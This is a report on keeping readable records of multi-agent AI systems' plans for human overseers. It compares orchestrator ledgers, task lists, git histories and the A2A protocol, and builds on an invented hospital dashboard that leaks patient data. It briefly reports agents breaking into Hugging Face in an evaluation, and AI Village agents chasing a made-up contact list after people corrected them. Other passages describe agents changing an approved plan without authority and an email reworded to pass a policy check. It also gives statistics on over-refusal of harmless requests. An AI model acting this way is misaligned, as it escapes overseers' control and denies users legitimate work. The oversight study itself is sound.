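# Recording the Collective Plan of Multi-Agent AI Systems for Human Oversight

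## How a group of AI agents comes to have a plan, and why overseers need to see it

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents that work together on one job. An agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as search, code or messages. In one common arrangement, an agent called the orchestrator divides the job into tasks and gives them to worker agents. A message or entry that gives an agent a task is called an assignment. The group's collective plan consists of the shared goal, its division into tasks, the choice of who does each task and the way the results combine.

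A plan record is a stored account, readable by overseers, of the collective plan and its changes. An overseer is a person who approves, watches, stops or audits the system, or a tool that does so for them. Work on agent safety has largely dealt with single agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026), a study the department commissioned from Gradient Institute, instead starts from the premise that a system of individually safe and reliable agents may still be unsafe, and that nobody can find its failures by examining the agents one at a time.

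### Why developers divide the work

The obvious reasons to use a group of agents are speed and coverage. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a request to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 share index. A single agent failed after searching for them one by one, but a group that divided the search found the correct answers. On Anthropic's internal test of research questions, the group scored 90.2% higher than a single agent. Much of that gain may come from processing more text, since Anthropic's multi-agent runs use about 15 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) as an ordinary chat.

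Another reason is the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at one time. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes a customer support agent that has to look up an order while it diagnoses a technical fault. The lookup adds more than 2,000 tokens of order history, most of them irrelevant to the fault. A separate agent can read the history and pass back the 50 to 100 tokens that matter. An agent with 20 or more tools also often struggles to pick the right one, so developers give smaller sets to specialised agents.

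Dividing work among agents can also lower performance. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of group across 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, with the same tools and matched computing budgets. On financial analysis, an orchestrated group raised the average score from 0.349 to 0.631. On a planning game set in Minecraft, where each step depends on the last, every kind of group did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. A single agent could craft an item in three turns. An orchestrated group assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that all of them could already see, and a third to craft the item.

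Kim and colleagues attribute the loss to fragmentation. A single agent keeps the whole history in one place, whereas a group has to compress it into messages, which leave some of it out. The newest models they tested were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the exact figures have probably changed since. Fragmentation also matters for oversight, because whatever the messages leave out is missing for anyone who reads them later. The simplest remedy is to start with a single agent, as Anthropic advises developers to do. It reports that some teams spent months on elaborate groups before getting equivalent results by giving one agent better instructions.

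### An invented example: the hospital dashboard

In this invented example, a hospital wants a dashboard of missed appointments, which it will publish to an outside supplier, and requires that no patient be identifiable. It gives the job to an orchestrator with four worker agents, A to D. The orchestrator divides the job into seven tasks.

| Task | Worker agent | Tasks that must come first |
|---|---|---|
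| 1. Export ages and postcodes | A | none |
| 2. Export appointment dates and clinics | B | none |
| 3. Clean the data | C | 1 and 2 |
| 4. Compute missed-appointment rates | C | 3 |
| 5. Join the tables | C | 3 |
| 6. Build the dashboard | D | 4 and 5 |
| 7. Publish it | D | 6 |

The right-hand column amounts to a task graph, a drawing of the tasks as points with arrows from each task to those that depend on it. Both exports have a row number in place of the patient's name, and worker agent C uses that number to join them.

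The hospital's rules permit each of these tasks on its own, but together they could reveal a patient's identity. Once C has joined the exports and D has published the result, the supplier can filter the dashboard down to a single row showing a patient's age, postcode, and the clinic and date of a missed appointment. Anyone who knows a patient of that age in that postcode can probably work out who it is.

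The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) describes in *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* how separate sources that identify nobody can identify a person in combination. Its example table lists six hospital patients by age band, hospital area and diagnosis, without names. Age band and area are enough to isolate four of the six, although the ICO adds that isolating a record does not by itself reveal who the person is. The hospital's joined table is more detailed than the ICO's. HIPAA, a US privacy rule for health data, has a "safe harbor" method for removing identities that requires removing both zip codes and admission dates, as Diné College's *List of Identifying Information* (2024) shows.

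The nearest experimental parallel is *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, in which Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) split data among agents so that none held anything sensitive. For example, one agent could match customer numbers to names, and another could match them to purchases. A hostile questioner then followed a correct sequence of queries and combined the answers. Two of the tested models refused only 31% to 39% of the sensitive queries when they just reasoned step by step before answering. When each agent also tried to guess the questioner's goal, refusals rose to between 89% and 97%, but success on harmless requests fell to between 53% and 62%. Agents that pooled their query histories and voted refused 86% to 90% of the sensitive queries and still succeeded on 66% to 70% of the harmless ones.

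So an agent that sees only its own piece can be careful, but it then refuses legitimate work as well. Pooling what the agents see seems to reduce those refusals, though the voting may account for part of the improvement. The hospital also has no hostile questioner, and its agents would do the harm in the ordinary course of a job somebody asked for.

### Three forms a collective plan can take

The hospital's orchestrator could write down the whole plan before any worker agent starts: the goal with its condition about patients, the seven tasks, their order and who does each. An overseer would then have one document to read. The lead agent in Anthropic's research system does something similar, saving a plan to memory in case the context window overflows. But agents revise their approach as they learn more, and if nobody updates the document, it describes work that the group is no longer doing.

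Alternatively, the orchestrator could send out four assignments without writing down an overall plan. The plan is then spread over separate messages. A's message mentions ages and postcodes, D's mentions a supplier, and possibly none of the four mentions the condition about patients. To see the whole plan, an overseer would have to collect the messages and work out the dependencies between them. Gaps and overlaps are hard to see when the assignments are separate. Early versions of Anthropic's system sent out assignments as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker agent studied the 2021 shortage of car chips, while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. Each assignment looks reasonable until someone compares all three. Anthropic concluded that each worker agent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries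 to its task.

In some groups, nobody writes the plan. Kim and colleagues distinguish communication (passing messages) from coordination (directing who does what). The two are fairly separate when there is an orchestrator, but they merge when agents talk to each other as equals, and the direction of the work emerges from the conversation. Agents may not even need to send messages. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, describes agents that infer each other's intentions from their actions and from changes in the shared environment.

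The Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes a small case in which one of several agents sharing a file system hallucinated a contact list and asked another to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied 93 contacts. The rest took the file as evidence that a real list had existed and had recently become corrupted, and the whole group tried to recover it, although people repeatedly told them that there had never been a list. The group had acquired a shared goal that no person had set and no agent had written down as a plan. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation also organised themselves through messages, on a far larger scale, when they broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face.

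How the agents in a system are connected does not determine which form their plan takes. A group with an orchestrator may still have a scattered plan. Qi and colleagues describe hybrid systems in which a central agent sets the strategy and the agents below it decide how to execute it. In the hospital example, the orchestrator might write down all seven tasks, and C and D might then agree in two messages to add a filter by postcode. The plan would then be split between the orchestrator's document and the messages between C and D.

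### What overseers use the plan for

Most systems can produce a trace, a time-ordered log of what agents read, wrote, called and sent. Whether a complete enough trace makes a plan record unnecessary depends on what the overseer is trying to do.

Before work starts there are no actions to list, so anyone who wants to approve the job has to approve a plan. Approving the tasks one by one is not enough. In the hospital case, all seven approvals are correct, yet together they allow a breach of privacy. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for checking agents, states that verifying each agent separately is insufficient because of communication, delegation and emergent interactions. An approver therefore needs to see the tasks together, with their dependencies, the condition attached to the goal, and the destination of the result. A data protection officer who saw these on one page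 would probably question the arrow from task 5 to task 6.

Much of the work worth giving to agents cannot be planned in advance, which is a serious objection to approving plans before work starts. Anthropic makes this point about research, where each finding changes what to look for next. An approval then covers only the version of the plan that the overseer saw. It remains useful if significant changes go back to the overseer for a new decision, which requires a record of both the original plan and the changes.

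Overseers following the work face a different difficulty, because a list of actions does not show which actions are missing. Suppose the hospital's officer approves the plan on condition that C removes the postcodes before the join, but C omits this step. The trace shows two exports, some cleaning, a join, a dashboard and a publication, all permitted and in a sensible order. Only a reader who knows that the postcodes should have been removed will notice the gap. *Soteria* (2026), a system that makes an agent keep to an explicit plan, shows how software can do this checking. In one published run, the agent tried to skip a required check while handling a cancellation. The system blocked the call and returned a list of the actions allowed at that point, and the agent then went back and corrected itself. The run involved a single agent, and the method can catch only departures from the plan.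 If the plan leaves out the removal of postcodes, the agent can follow it perfectly and still expose the patients.

To stop or correct the work, an overseer has to judge an action when an agent attempts it, and the action alone may not provide enough information. *PolicyGuard* (2026) puts a checking model between an agent and its tools. The checker reads the full conversation before any call that would change something, then either allows the call or blocks it and explains what is missing. The paper argues formally that if identical calls need different decisions after different histories, a checker that cannot see the history will make errors however much it is otherwise improved.

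Suppose, for example, that the hospital's agents make the same call, "publish the dashboard", ten times. In seven cases the dashboard holds only rates per clinic, and in three it holds joined patient rows. A checker that sees only the call has to treat all ten alike, so it is wrong three times if it allows them and seven times if it blocks them. In general, if a share *p* of identical calls should be blocked, the checker's error rate cannot fall below the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. The problem is harder with several agents because the relevant history is spread across the group, and D's own conversation may contain neither the exports nor the condition about patients.

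The overseer also has to know where to intervene. Halting A after its export has reached C would not prevent the disclosure, but holding task 7 would. C could meanwhile redo task 5 with totals per clinic, and the rates from task 4 could stand. To make that choice, the overseer needs the task graph and has to know which agent is doing what. An instruction to the orchestrator may not be enough. In Anthropic's system as of June 2025, the lead agent waited for each set of worker agents to finish and could not steer them in the meantime. In the contact list case, people intervened repeatedly and the group still carried on. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources suggests a return to the last known good state as one control, which requires somebody to know when the work went wrong.

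The trace matters most after an incident, when investigators try to reconstruct what happened. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what they would need: the prompts, the outside information that reached the model, its reasoning, its planned and actual actions, timestamps and identifiers, and the state of each tool before, during and after use. The paper recommends that developers and deployers store complete inputs and outputs by default, for a limited period that they can extend if an investigation requires it. In the hospital, however, a complete trace would contain the patient data that the job was supposed to protect.

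Even a complete trace may not show why C joined patient-level rows. The orchestrator may have told it to, C may have misread an assignment to join clinic totals, or D may have asked C for more detail so that its filters would work. The join and the publication could look the same in each case, but the remedy would differ. Qi and colleagues note that as runs grow longer and agents depend more on one another, finding the responsible agent and the decisive step by hand becomes inefficient and does not scale. Investigators can read an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it acts or answers, but Ezell and colleagues caution that this text does not always reflect the reasoning behind the action. More reliable evidence comes from the delegation chain, which is the line of assignments from an action back to the person who set the goal, and from the version of the plan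 in force when C ran the join. Both records are more trustworthy in a tamper-evident log, which lets a reader detect later changes to an entry. Without one, an agent or an employee could rewrite the assignment unnoticed after the patients complained.

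## Where current multi-agent systems keep their plan

The software that runs the agents largely determines how much the hospital's investigators could recover. Current designs range from a ledger kept by the orchestrator to a protocol under which agents from different companies keep their plans private.

### An orchestrator's ledger: Magentic-One

Microsoft's Magentic-One (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) has an explicit written plan. The system consists of an orchestrator and four worker agents, which operate a web browser, read files, write code and run it. Microsoft tested it with GPT-4o and o1-preview, which are now long out of date, but still maintains the design.

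Before it assigns anything, the orchestrator fills in a "task ledger". It lists the facts it has, the facts somebody must look up, the facts somebody must work out, and its own educated guesses. It then adds a plan in ordinary language, a sequence of steps with an agent assigned to each. A separate "progress ledger" follows the work. At every turn the orchestrator answers five questions in it:

- Is the request fully satisfied?
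- Is the team repeating itself?
- Is it making progress?
- Which agent should go next?
- What instruction should that agent get?

*AgentX* (2025), which ran Magentic-One for comparison with its own system, reports that every agent, including the workers, receives the list of facts and the plan. Each agent also receives the previous agent's account of what its tools returned, but not that agent's full context window. In the hospital example, worker agent D would therefore see the condition about patients if the orchestrator had copied it into the ledger, but would know C's joined table mainly from C's description.

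The orchestrator counts the turns in which the team loops or makes no progress. Once the count exceeds two, it analyzes what went wrong, updates the facts and rewrites the plan. The system then clears every agent's context so that they all restart from the new plan. This keeps agents from following an outdated plan, but it also removes the old plan from their context. Fourney and colleagues describe the task ledger as short-term memory for the duration of the task, so a reviewer who wants an earlier version would probably have to look for it in the logs. The logs are very detailed, and reading them by hand was so slow that the researchers used GPT-4o to write a post-mortem of each run.

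The plan is a hint that no agent has to follow exactly, and none of the five questions is about which step of the plan an instruction belongs to. If the orchestrator told C to join patient rows, a reviewer with complete logs could read both the plan and the instruction and still have to guess whether the instruction carried out the plan or departed from it.

The ledgers seem to help the agents themselves. On GAIA, a set of questions for general AI assistants, performance fell by 31% when Fourney and colleagues replaced the orchestrator with a simpler one that had no ledgers. However, the simpler orchestrator also did not plan, detect loops or give explicit instructions, so the experiment cannot show how much of the benefit came from writing things down.

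The current successor is the "Magentic" pattern in Microsoft Agent Framework, a toolkit for building groups of agents. According to Microsoft's *Agent Framework's Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026), the pattern became stable in the toolkit's Python and .NET versions in July 2026. Developers now supply their own worker agents, and Microsoft warns that nobody has tested the pattern's performance outside the original design.

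Plan review is the useful addition for overseers. If the developer switches it on, the system shows a person the plan before work starts. The person can approve the plan or send back comments, which make the orchestrator plan again. When the work stalls and the orchestrator replans, the person can also review the new plan alongside the current progress ledger. In Microsoft's sample code, pressing Enter without typing anything counts as approval, so a person can easily approve a plan without reading it.

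Without plan review, the orchestrator revises the plan on its own. One of Microsoft's samples allows two resets, so an unattended run could presumably go through three versions of the plan. The software emits the plan and the progress ledger as events while it runs, and a developer's program can capture them. The sample code prints them to the screen but doesn't save them. A hospital would therefore still have the plan a month later only if its developer had chosen to save it, probably long before anyone thought about an investigation.

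### A plan saved to memory: Anthropic's research system

The orchestrator in Anthropic's research system also writes a plan before it creates any worker agents, but mainly for its own use. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that the system truncates a context window that exceeds 200,000 tokens. The orchestrator writes the plan early, so the plan is likely to be among the oldest text in the window by then. A copy in external memory lets the orchestrator retrieve the plan after truncation removes the original.

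The danger is that an agent can lose part of a plan and carry on. Suppose the hospital's orchestrator kept no copy of the plan, and its context window overflowed during data cleaning. It might lose the condition about patients but keep the more recent messages about finishing the dashboard. Its next assignment to D would look normal, and an overseer would have to compare it with the original request to notice that anything was missing.

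Long contexts can cause problems even before the window is full. *MechMath Agent Team* (2026), which describes a group of agents for mathematical research, attributes "fuzzy memory" and drifting attention to them. Its orchestrator looks up the state of the work in a separate ledger instead of relying on the conversation. Each entry has an identifier, a task description, an owner and a status, and software checks that every pending task has an owner. The paper also argues that fixed fields make it harder for agents to use vague language to claim progress they haven't made. However, a ledger preserves only what is entered in it, so an orchestrator that left the condition about patients out of its saved plan would retrieve the plan without it.

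For very long jobs, Anthropic has agents summarise each finished phase and store the essentials in external memory. An agent nearing its context limit can start worker agents with empty contexts and hand the work over to them. Each summary and handover can lose details, much as Kim and colleagues found when groups compress their history into messages. Anthropic partly addresses this by letting worker agents save their output to files and send the orchestrator only a reference. This also helps reviewers, who can read both what a worker agent produced and what the orchestrator made of it.

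Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that a worker agent gets the whole plan with its assignment, and in the 2025 version workers could not coordinate with one another. Workers also do their own planning in the reasoning text they write between tool calls, so part of the collective plan exists only in their contexts.

After each batch of results, the orchestrator decides whether to finish, create more worker agents or change its strategy. Anthropic does not say whether a new strategy replaces the saved plan or is saved alongside it, or how long the system keeps either. Rerunning the job would not reliably recover a lost plan, because agents with identical starting points may take completely different routes.

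When users complained that agents were missing obvious information, Anthropic's engineers could not tell why, so the company added full tracing. It also monitors patterns in the agents' decisions and interactions. This monitoring excludes the contents of individual conversations to protect users' privacy. Someone who saw only those patterns might learn that the orchestrator had created five worker agents, but not what it had asked them to do.

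### A shared task list: agent teams in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programming with AI agents, can run several sessions as a team, with one session as the orchestrator and the others as worker agents. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes the feature as experimental, and users have to switch it on. Once it is on, the orchestrator can start worker agents without asking for confirmation, so a team can form even when the user has not requested one.

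The shared task list holds the formal part of the plan. Each task is pending, in progress or completed, and can depend on other tasks. The orchestrator can assign a task, or a worker agent that has finished its work can claim the next available task. The software prevents an agent from claiming a task before the tasks it depends on are complete, so in the hospital example, C could not start joining the tables until the cleaning was done. Anthropic suggests three to five worker agents with five or six tasks each, or 15 to 30 tasks in total, which is few enough for a person to read.

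The rest of the plan is in the messages. Each agent has a mailbox file, and any agent can write to any other without going through the orchestrator. For instance, C and D's agreement to filter by postcode does not have to appear on the task list. The user can also redirect a worker agent directly, so even a change made by a person may be missing from the list. Some agents lack the tools to read and edit the list, so they coordinate only by message.

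A new worker agent receives the project's standing instructions and an opening prompt from the orchestrator, but not the orchestrator's conversation with the user. A privacy condition that the user mentioned only in that conversation would reach the worker only if the orchestrator passed it on.

Claude Code's plan approval step provides less oversight than its name suggests. When the orchestrator is in a planning mode, any worker agent it starts can only read until it has submitted a plan for approval. Claude Code then approves the plan as soon as it arrives, without review by the orchestrator. The user still gets permission prompts for the worker agent's edits and commands, but each prompt covers a single action, so this has the same weakness as approving the hospital's seven tasks one at a time.

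Developers can add a stronger check by having Claude Code run a script whenever an agent creates a task or marks one complete. The script can block the change. A hospital, for example, could reject any new task that mentioned patient-level data, although an agent could still arrange the same work by message. In Claude Code's automatic permission mode, a classifier also reviews each message before delivery and treats an agent's claim that the user has approved something as untrusted.

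When the session ends, Claude Code deletes the directory that holds the team's membership file, and presumably the mailbox files in the same directory. The task list stays on the user's computer under the same retention setting as the session transcripts. Those transcripts probably contain many of the messages, since the agents sent and read them during the sessions, but a reviewer would have to collect them session by session.

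Even the surviving task list may be wrong. Anthropic lists as a known limitation that worker agents sometimes fail to mark tasks as completed, which blocks dependent tasks. The orchestrator may also decide that the team has finished when tasks remain. The documentation describes the current status of tasks but mentions no history of changes to the list, so a reviewer might see that task 5 was complete but not whether its description had changed.

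### A code repository without an orchestrator: the C compiler project

Early in 2026, an Anthropic researcher had 16 agents write a C compiler with no orchestrator. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that they produced 100,000 lines of code in nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks. Their output totaled 140 million tokens, 700 times the size of a 200,000-token context window, so no single agent could have held the whole history in its context. Each session started in a fresh environment, and the agent had to work out the state of the project from the repository, the shared store of code and its past versions.

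The agents coordinated through small text files. To claim a task, an agent added a file with a name such as "parse_if_statement.txt" to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version control system, git, forced the later one to pick another. When an agent finished, it merged its work into the shared code and removed its file. Carlini provided no other way for agents to communicate and no process for managing high-level goals. In most cases an agent took up what he calls the "next most obvious" problem.

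The agents also had instructions to keep progress files up to date for whoever came next, and an agent stuck on a bug often recorded failed approaches and remaining tasks. These notes were the closest thing the project had to a written plan, though they described the state of the work more than how the pieces were meant to fit together.

Git keeps old versions, so the claim files remain in the history after agents remove them, and anyone can see in the published repository which tasks agents claimed and when. Carlini's setup also wrote each session's output to a log file named after the version of the code the session started from, so a reviewer with those logs could match a session to the state of the project at the time.

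The history doesn't record why the work was divided as it was. For a while the agents could each take a different failing test, but compiling the Linux kernel was one giant task, so they all hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this with a new test program that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random remainder with the agents' own. The agents then found bugs in different files and could work in parallel again. A reviewer who looked only at the claim files would see the agents spread out across the code but find no instruction to do so.

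So the tests contained much of the plan, and a person wrote or chose them. Carlini stresses that they had to be nearly perfect, or the agents would solve the wrong problem. That standard is hard to meet outside programming. Agents working this way on the hospital's dashboard might follow the rule about patients if a test failed whenever a row could identify someone. If the rule appeared only in a document, the dashboard could pass every test and still break it.

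### Agents that keep their plans private: the A2A protocol

In all these designs, one organisation can run every agent and could in principle keep everything the agents write. But the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, which Google published in April 2025, is a standard for agents that may have different owners. Ghumare's (2026) developer guide, *A2A v1.0*, reports that version 1.0 was frozen in March 2026 and that the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in August.

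An agent that uses the protocol publishes a "card" describing what it can do and how to reach it. When another agent sends it a message, the receiving agent usually opens a task. According to Google Cloud's *Task*, the task's record has an identifier, a status, the message history, the results and a field for other metadata. Another identifier groups related tasks and messages. The requesting agent can ask for the status, keep a connection open for updates or receive notifications, and so learn, for example, that the task is under way, needs more input or has failed.

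None of these fields is meant for a plan, although two owners could presumably agree to put one in the metadata. The omission is deliberate, because the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* aims to let agents work together without access to each other's internals. Ghumare explains that a caller does not get the other agent's tools, memory, model or internal plan. That presumably suits a company that wants to sell an agent's services without revealing how the agent works.

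Suppose the hospital's outside supplier builds the dashboard with its own agent. The hospital's orchestrator sends the joined table, sees the task's status change from "submitted" to "working" to "completed", and gets a dashboard back. The supplier's agent might have done all the work itself or passed the patient rows to an agent at a third company, and the hospital's record could look identical either way. To follow the delegation chain further, the hospital's investigators would need the supplier's records, and then perhaps the third company's.

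The protocol preserves the order of requests fairly well. According to the A2A Project's *Life of a Task*, a finished task cannot be restarted, so a request for changes leads to a new task or a plain reply. The new request can carry the same group identifier and point back to the original task. Revising the dashboard would therefore not overwrite the record of the first version, and a reviewer could see which request produced which result.

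Even this outer record has two gaps. An agent may answer a simple request with a single message and never open a task. How long a task's record lasts also depends on whoever runs the agent. The sample servers in Ghumare's guide keep tasks in the program's working memory, which is normally lost when the program stops. They are teaching examples, and a serious deployment would probably use permanent storage, but the hospital cannot tell from the supplier's status updates whether the supplier does.

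### The five designs compared

Magentic-One has the most explicit plan, written out in full, but uses it as working memory. The most durable record is the compiler project's public history, though nobody planned that job as a whole. In the table, "what survives" means what the makers document, and a careful developer could keep more in most cases.

| Design | What agents write down | Which agents read it | How it changes | What survives the run | What a reviewer could not recover |
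|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One and its successor | Facts, guesses, a plan with an agent for each step, and answers to five progress questions | All agents get the facts and plan | The orchestrator rewrites the plan when work stalls; in the successor, a person can review it | Detailed logs in the 2024 research system; in the successor, whatever the developer saves | Which step of the plan an action served |
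| Anthropic's research system | A plan in the orchestrator's memory, and a separate assignment for each worker agent | The orchestrator reads the plan; worker agents get their own assignments | The orchestrator can change strategy after each batch of results | Traces and saved outputs, for a period Anthropic does not state | Possibly, earlier versions of the plan |
| Claude Code agent teams | A task list with dependencies, and messages in mailboxes | Agents with the task tools read the list; each message goes to one agent | Agents add, claim and complete tasks, or agree changes by message | The task list and transcripts, for a period the user can set; probably not the mailboxes | The list's earlier states, and side agreements missing from the transcripts |
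| C compiler project | Claim files, progress notes and code | Every agent, through the repository | Agents pick new tasks; a person changes the tests | The full git history | An overall plan, which never existed, and the reasons for most choices of task |
| A2A protocol | A card for each agent; for each task, its status, messages and results | The agents on either side of the request | A follow-up to a finished task opens a new task or gets a plain reply | Whatever each owner stores | The other agent's internal plan, and any work it passed on |

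## What a record of the goal and its tasks has to contain

Most of the gaps in the five designs are missing fields. Magentic-One's logs have no field that links an instruction to a step of the plan, and an A2A task record has no field for work that the other agent passes on. A usable plan record needs fields for the goal, the limits on the work, the tasks and what passes between them, the assumptions behind them, every change, and how the results were combined.

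The table gives such a record for the hospital dashboard. In this version of the example, the data protection officer approved a plan in which worker agent C would join the data tables but give D only totals. C and D later changed that arrangement between themselves.

| Field | Entry for the hospital's job | What an overseer can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Goal in the requester's words | "A dashboard of missed appointments that we can publish to our supplier. No patient may be identifiable." | What did the person ask for? |
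| Goal as the orchestrator restated it | "Publish a dashboard of missed appointments to the supplier, with patient names removed." | Did the group understand the request? |
| Limits | Read-only access to the appointment system; no recipient except the supplier | What must the group not do? |
| Authority | The operations manager set the goal. Only the data protection officer can approve changes to the data that leaves the hospital. | Who can permit or change this? |
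| Task graph | Seven tasks. Task 5 passes totals per clinic and age band to task 6. | What depends on what, and which data moves? |
| Assignments | One entry for each task | Who is doing what, and why? |
| Facts | The two exports share a row number (A and B compared the files). | What has somebody checked? |
| Assumptions | Removing names makes the data anonymous (orchestrator; unchecked; tasks 5, 6 and 7 rely on it). | What could be wrong with the plan? |
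| Revisions | Version 2, 14:10: task 5 now passes patient rows to task 6. Author: C, at D's request. Reason: a filter by postcode. Approval: none. | Which plan was in force, and who changed it? |
| Combination of results | The dashboard uses the rates from task 4 and the patient rows from task 5. D tested the filters. Nobody compared the dashboard with the goal. | Does the whole meet the request? |

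Anyone who reads these entries together can explain the leak. The orchestrator turned "no patient may be identifiable" into "names removed". C and D still met that weaker condition when they switched from totals to patient rows. They had no authority to make the switch, and nobody compared the finished dashboard with the original request.

### The goal, its limits and who can change them

The two versions of the goal are worth keeping side by side because an error at this point affects everything after it. Gradient Institute's full report for the Department of Industry, Science and Resources cites Barrak's study of a group with a planner, an executor and a critic. In that study, a flawed plan at the first step was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received. An overseer can compare the two sentences in seconds, before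 any agent accesses patient data.

The restatement also shows how the orchestrator resolved anything vague in the request. "Identifiable" could mean identifiable to the supplier, to a neighbour or to anybody, and the hospital's manager may not have thought about the difference. The department's report recommends a similar record, called interpretation logging, at every handover. The system stores what each agent received and what the agent inferred from it. An agent's account of its own inference may be inaccurate, but even an inaccurate account gives the overseer something to correct.

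The record needs separate fields for the limits on the work and for which people or agents have the authority to permit something or change the plan. According to the department's report, agents tend to assume that a request from another agent has the necessary approval, so C would probably treat D's request for patient rows as legitimate. By reading the authority field, C could see that D had no power to change what leaves the hospital.

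### Tasks and assignments

Each arrow in a task graph needs a label for the data it carries. Task 5 came before task 6 in both versions of the hospital's plan, and the difference was in the data passed between them, so a graph showing only the order of the tasks would not have revealed the leak. A trace is a poor substitute for these labels. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditable Agents* that a trace records what each step did but not what it relied on, so the reader has to infer the dependencies.

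The assignment for task 5, as the orchestrator first gave it to C, might look like this:

- Purpose: let the dashboard compare clinics by patients' age.
- Inputs: the two cleaned tables from task 3.
- Permissions: read both tables and write totals; do not pass on patient rows.
- Output and recipient: totals per clinic and age band, for D.
- Test of completion: the totals agree with the cleaned tables, and none covers fewer than ten patients.
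- Given by: the orchestrator at 09:20, under version 1 of the plan.

The purpose helps C as well as the overseer. If C finds that ages are missing for one clinic, it can work out that the comparison by age will fail there and report the problem. An overseer can use the same line to judge whether C's output is more detailed than the purpose requires, for example because it includes patient rows, which are not needed to compare clinics by age.

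The test of completion determines when a task counts as done. If C only had to make the totals agree with the tables, it could pass with a total that covered a single patient. The minimum of ten is invented, and a real hospital would have to choose its own.

### Revisions and the combination of results

The record has to include the author, time and reason for each revision, and keep the old version readable. An investigator can then establish that C produced patient rows under version 2 and that the officer had approved only version 1.

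The record should also include rejected proposals. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check, changes the text and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the record omits the first attempt, an auditor cannot tell whether the email was routine or had been reworded to get around the policy.

The field for combined results covers a failure that can't be seen in any single assignment. Each agent checks its own piece, but none checks the final output against the user's overall request. The department's report calls this the task verification gap. The entry should also include what the orchestrator left out. If two worker agents reported different rates for the same clinic and the orchestrator kept only one, nobody could tell from the finished dashboard that the agents had disagreed.

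### Why assumptions need marking: the contact list that never existed

The agents that searched for a nonexistent contact list had no way to tell an assumption from a fact. The department's full report identifies the setting as AI Village, a public experiment in which AI models from several companies each have their own computer and share a group chat. AI Digest, which runs the experiment, published the original account in its *Season 2 Recap*.

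In mid-2025, four of the agents were organising an event in San Francisco. OpenAI's o3 made up a mailing list and told Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up, and Sonnet took this as an instruction to create an empty file. The search for the list lasted four days. Claude Opus 4 eventually put together a replacement from its own mailbox, but it contained only the agents and the project's helpdesk.

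The accounts differ on how the search ended. According to the department's report, a person stepped in after every agent had spent more than eight hours on it. According to AI Digest, the agents gave up and accepted that the list had never existed. The agents ran for two hours a day, so each could have spent about eight hours at most.

The reasoning was circular, since the file existed only because of o3's claim. AI Digest observed that the other agents tended to take o3's inventions at face value and write them to memory as "facts". A plan record could have contained two entries instead: "A list of 93 contacts exists. Source: o3. Evidence: none" and "Empty file. Created by Sonnet at o3's request". An agent that found the file could then have traced it back to the unsupported claim. The department's report similarly proposes tagging every shared file with its creator and the evidence behind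 it.

The agent o3 also invented a budget for the event. Sonnet negotiated with a venue by email before learning that it cost $7,500. If the budget entry had required the name of the person who set the amount, overseers would have had a name to check.

Labels might not have been enough. These agents carried on after people had told them plainly that they were wrong, and according to the department's report, none of its proposed measures is a clean fix. Newer models may invent less, but a label would still work better if it had consequences. For example, the hospital's software could have held the publication until a person had checked every assumption that task 7 relied on. The data protection officer would then have seen the assumption that "removing names makes the data anonymous" and would probably have rejected it.

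### Five dimensions of auditability

Nian and colleagues offer a test of whether a record is complete enough. They call a system auditable if it produces and keeps enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to decide whether it complied with a policy and who was responsible. The auditor's verdict has five parts, each depending on a different property of the evidence.

| Dimension | What the auditor has to establish | How the hospital's evidence could fall short |
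|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened | The log lists an export but not its columns |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context | Nobody recorded whether C began the data cleaning |
| Policy checkability | Whether the action complied | A rule depends on a field that the record lacks |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible | The join appears under C's name, without D's request |
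| Evidence integrity | Whether the evidence is trustworthy | An employee could edit an assignment afterwards without leaving a sign |

The paper also gives measures for each dimension. For action recoverability, coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, and fidelity is the average share of necessary fields kept for each recorded action. If the hospital logged all of its agents' relevant actions but kept only two of the eight fields needed to reconstruct each one, coverage would be 1 and fidelity would be 0.25. A dashboard based on that log could look complete but be nearly useless to an investigator.

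A plan record mostly helps with context, compliance and responsibility, while the trace shows the actions. Neither can be trusted if someone can change it without being noticed, which is why Nian and colleagues treat integrity as the foundation for these four.

The framework is still largely untested. The paper's experiments use the researchers' own tools and examine parts of the problem separately. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully audited a deployed system, and they do not say what score is good enough. Their argument that five dimensions suffice is also informal. The framework is therefore more useful as a checklist than as a pass-or-fail standard.

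### Why more logging cannot replace a missing field

The paper's Proposition 1 concerns rules that a machine can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval". Checking such a rule against a record has three possible results: the system complied, it violated the rule, or the record is insufficient to determine which.

Let *F* be the set of fields needed to decide a rule, and let *S* be the set of steps whose entries could help to decide it. *S* must contain at least one step. The proposition is that the result is "undecidable" if some field in *F* is missing from every entry about the steps in *S*. This follows because an auditor can decide the rule only with entries that together contain every field in *F*, and none of the entries contains the missing field.

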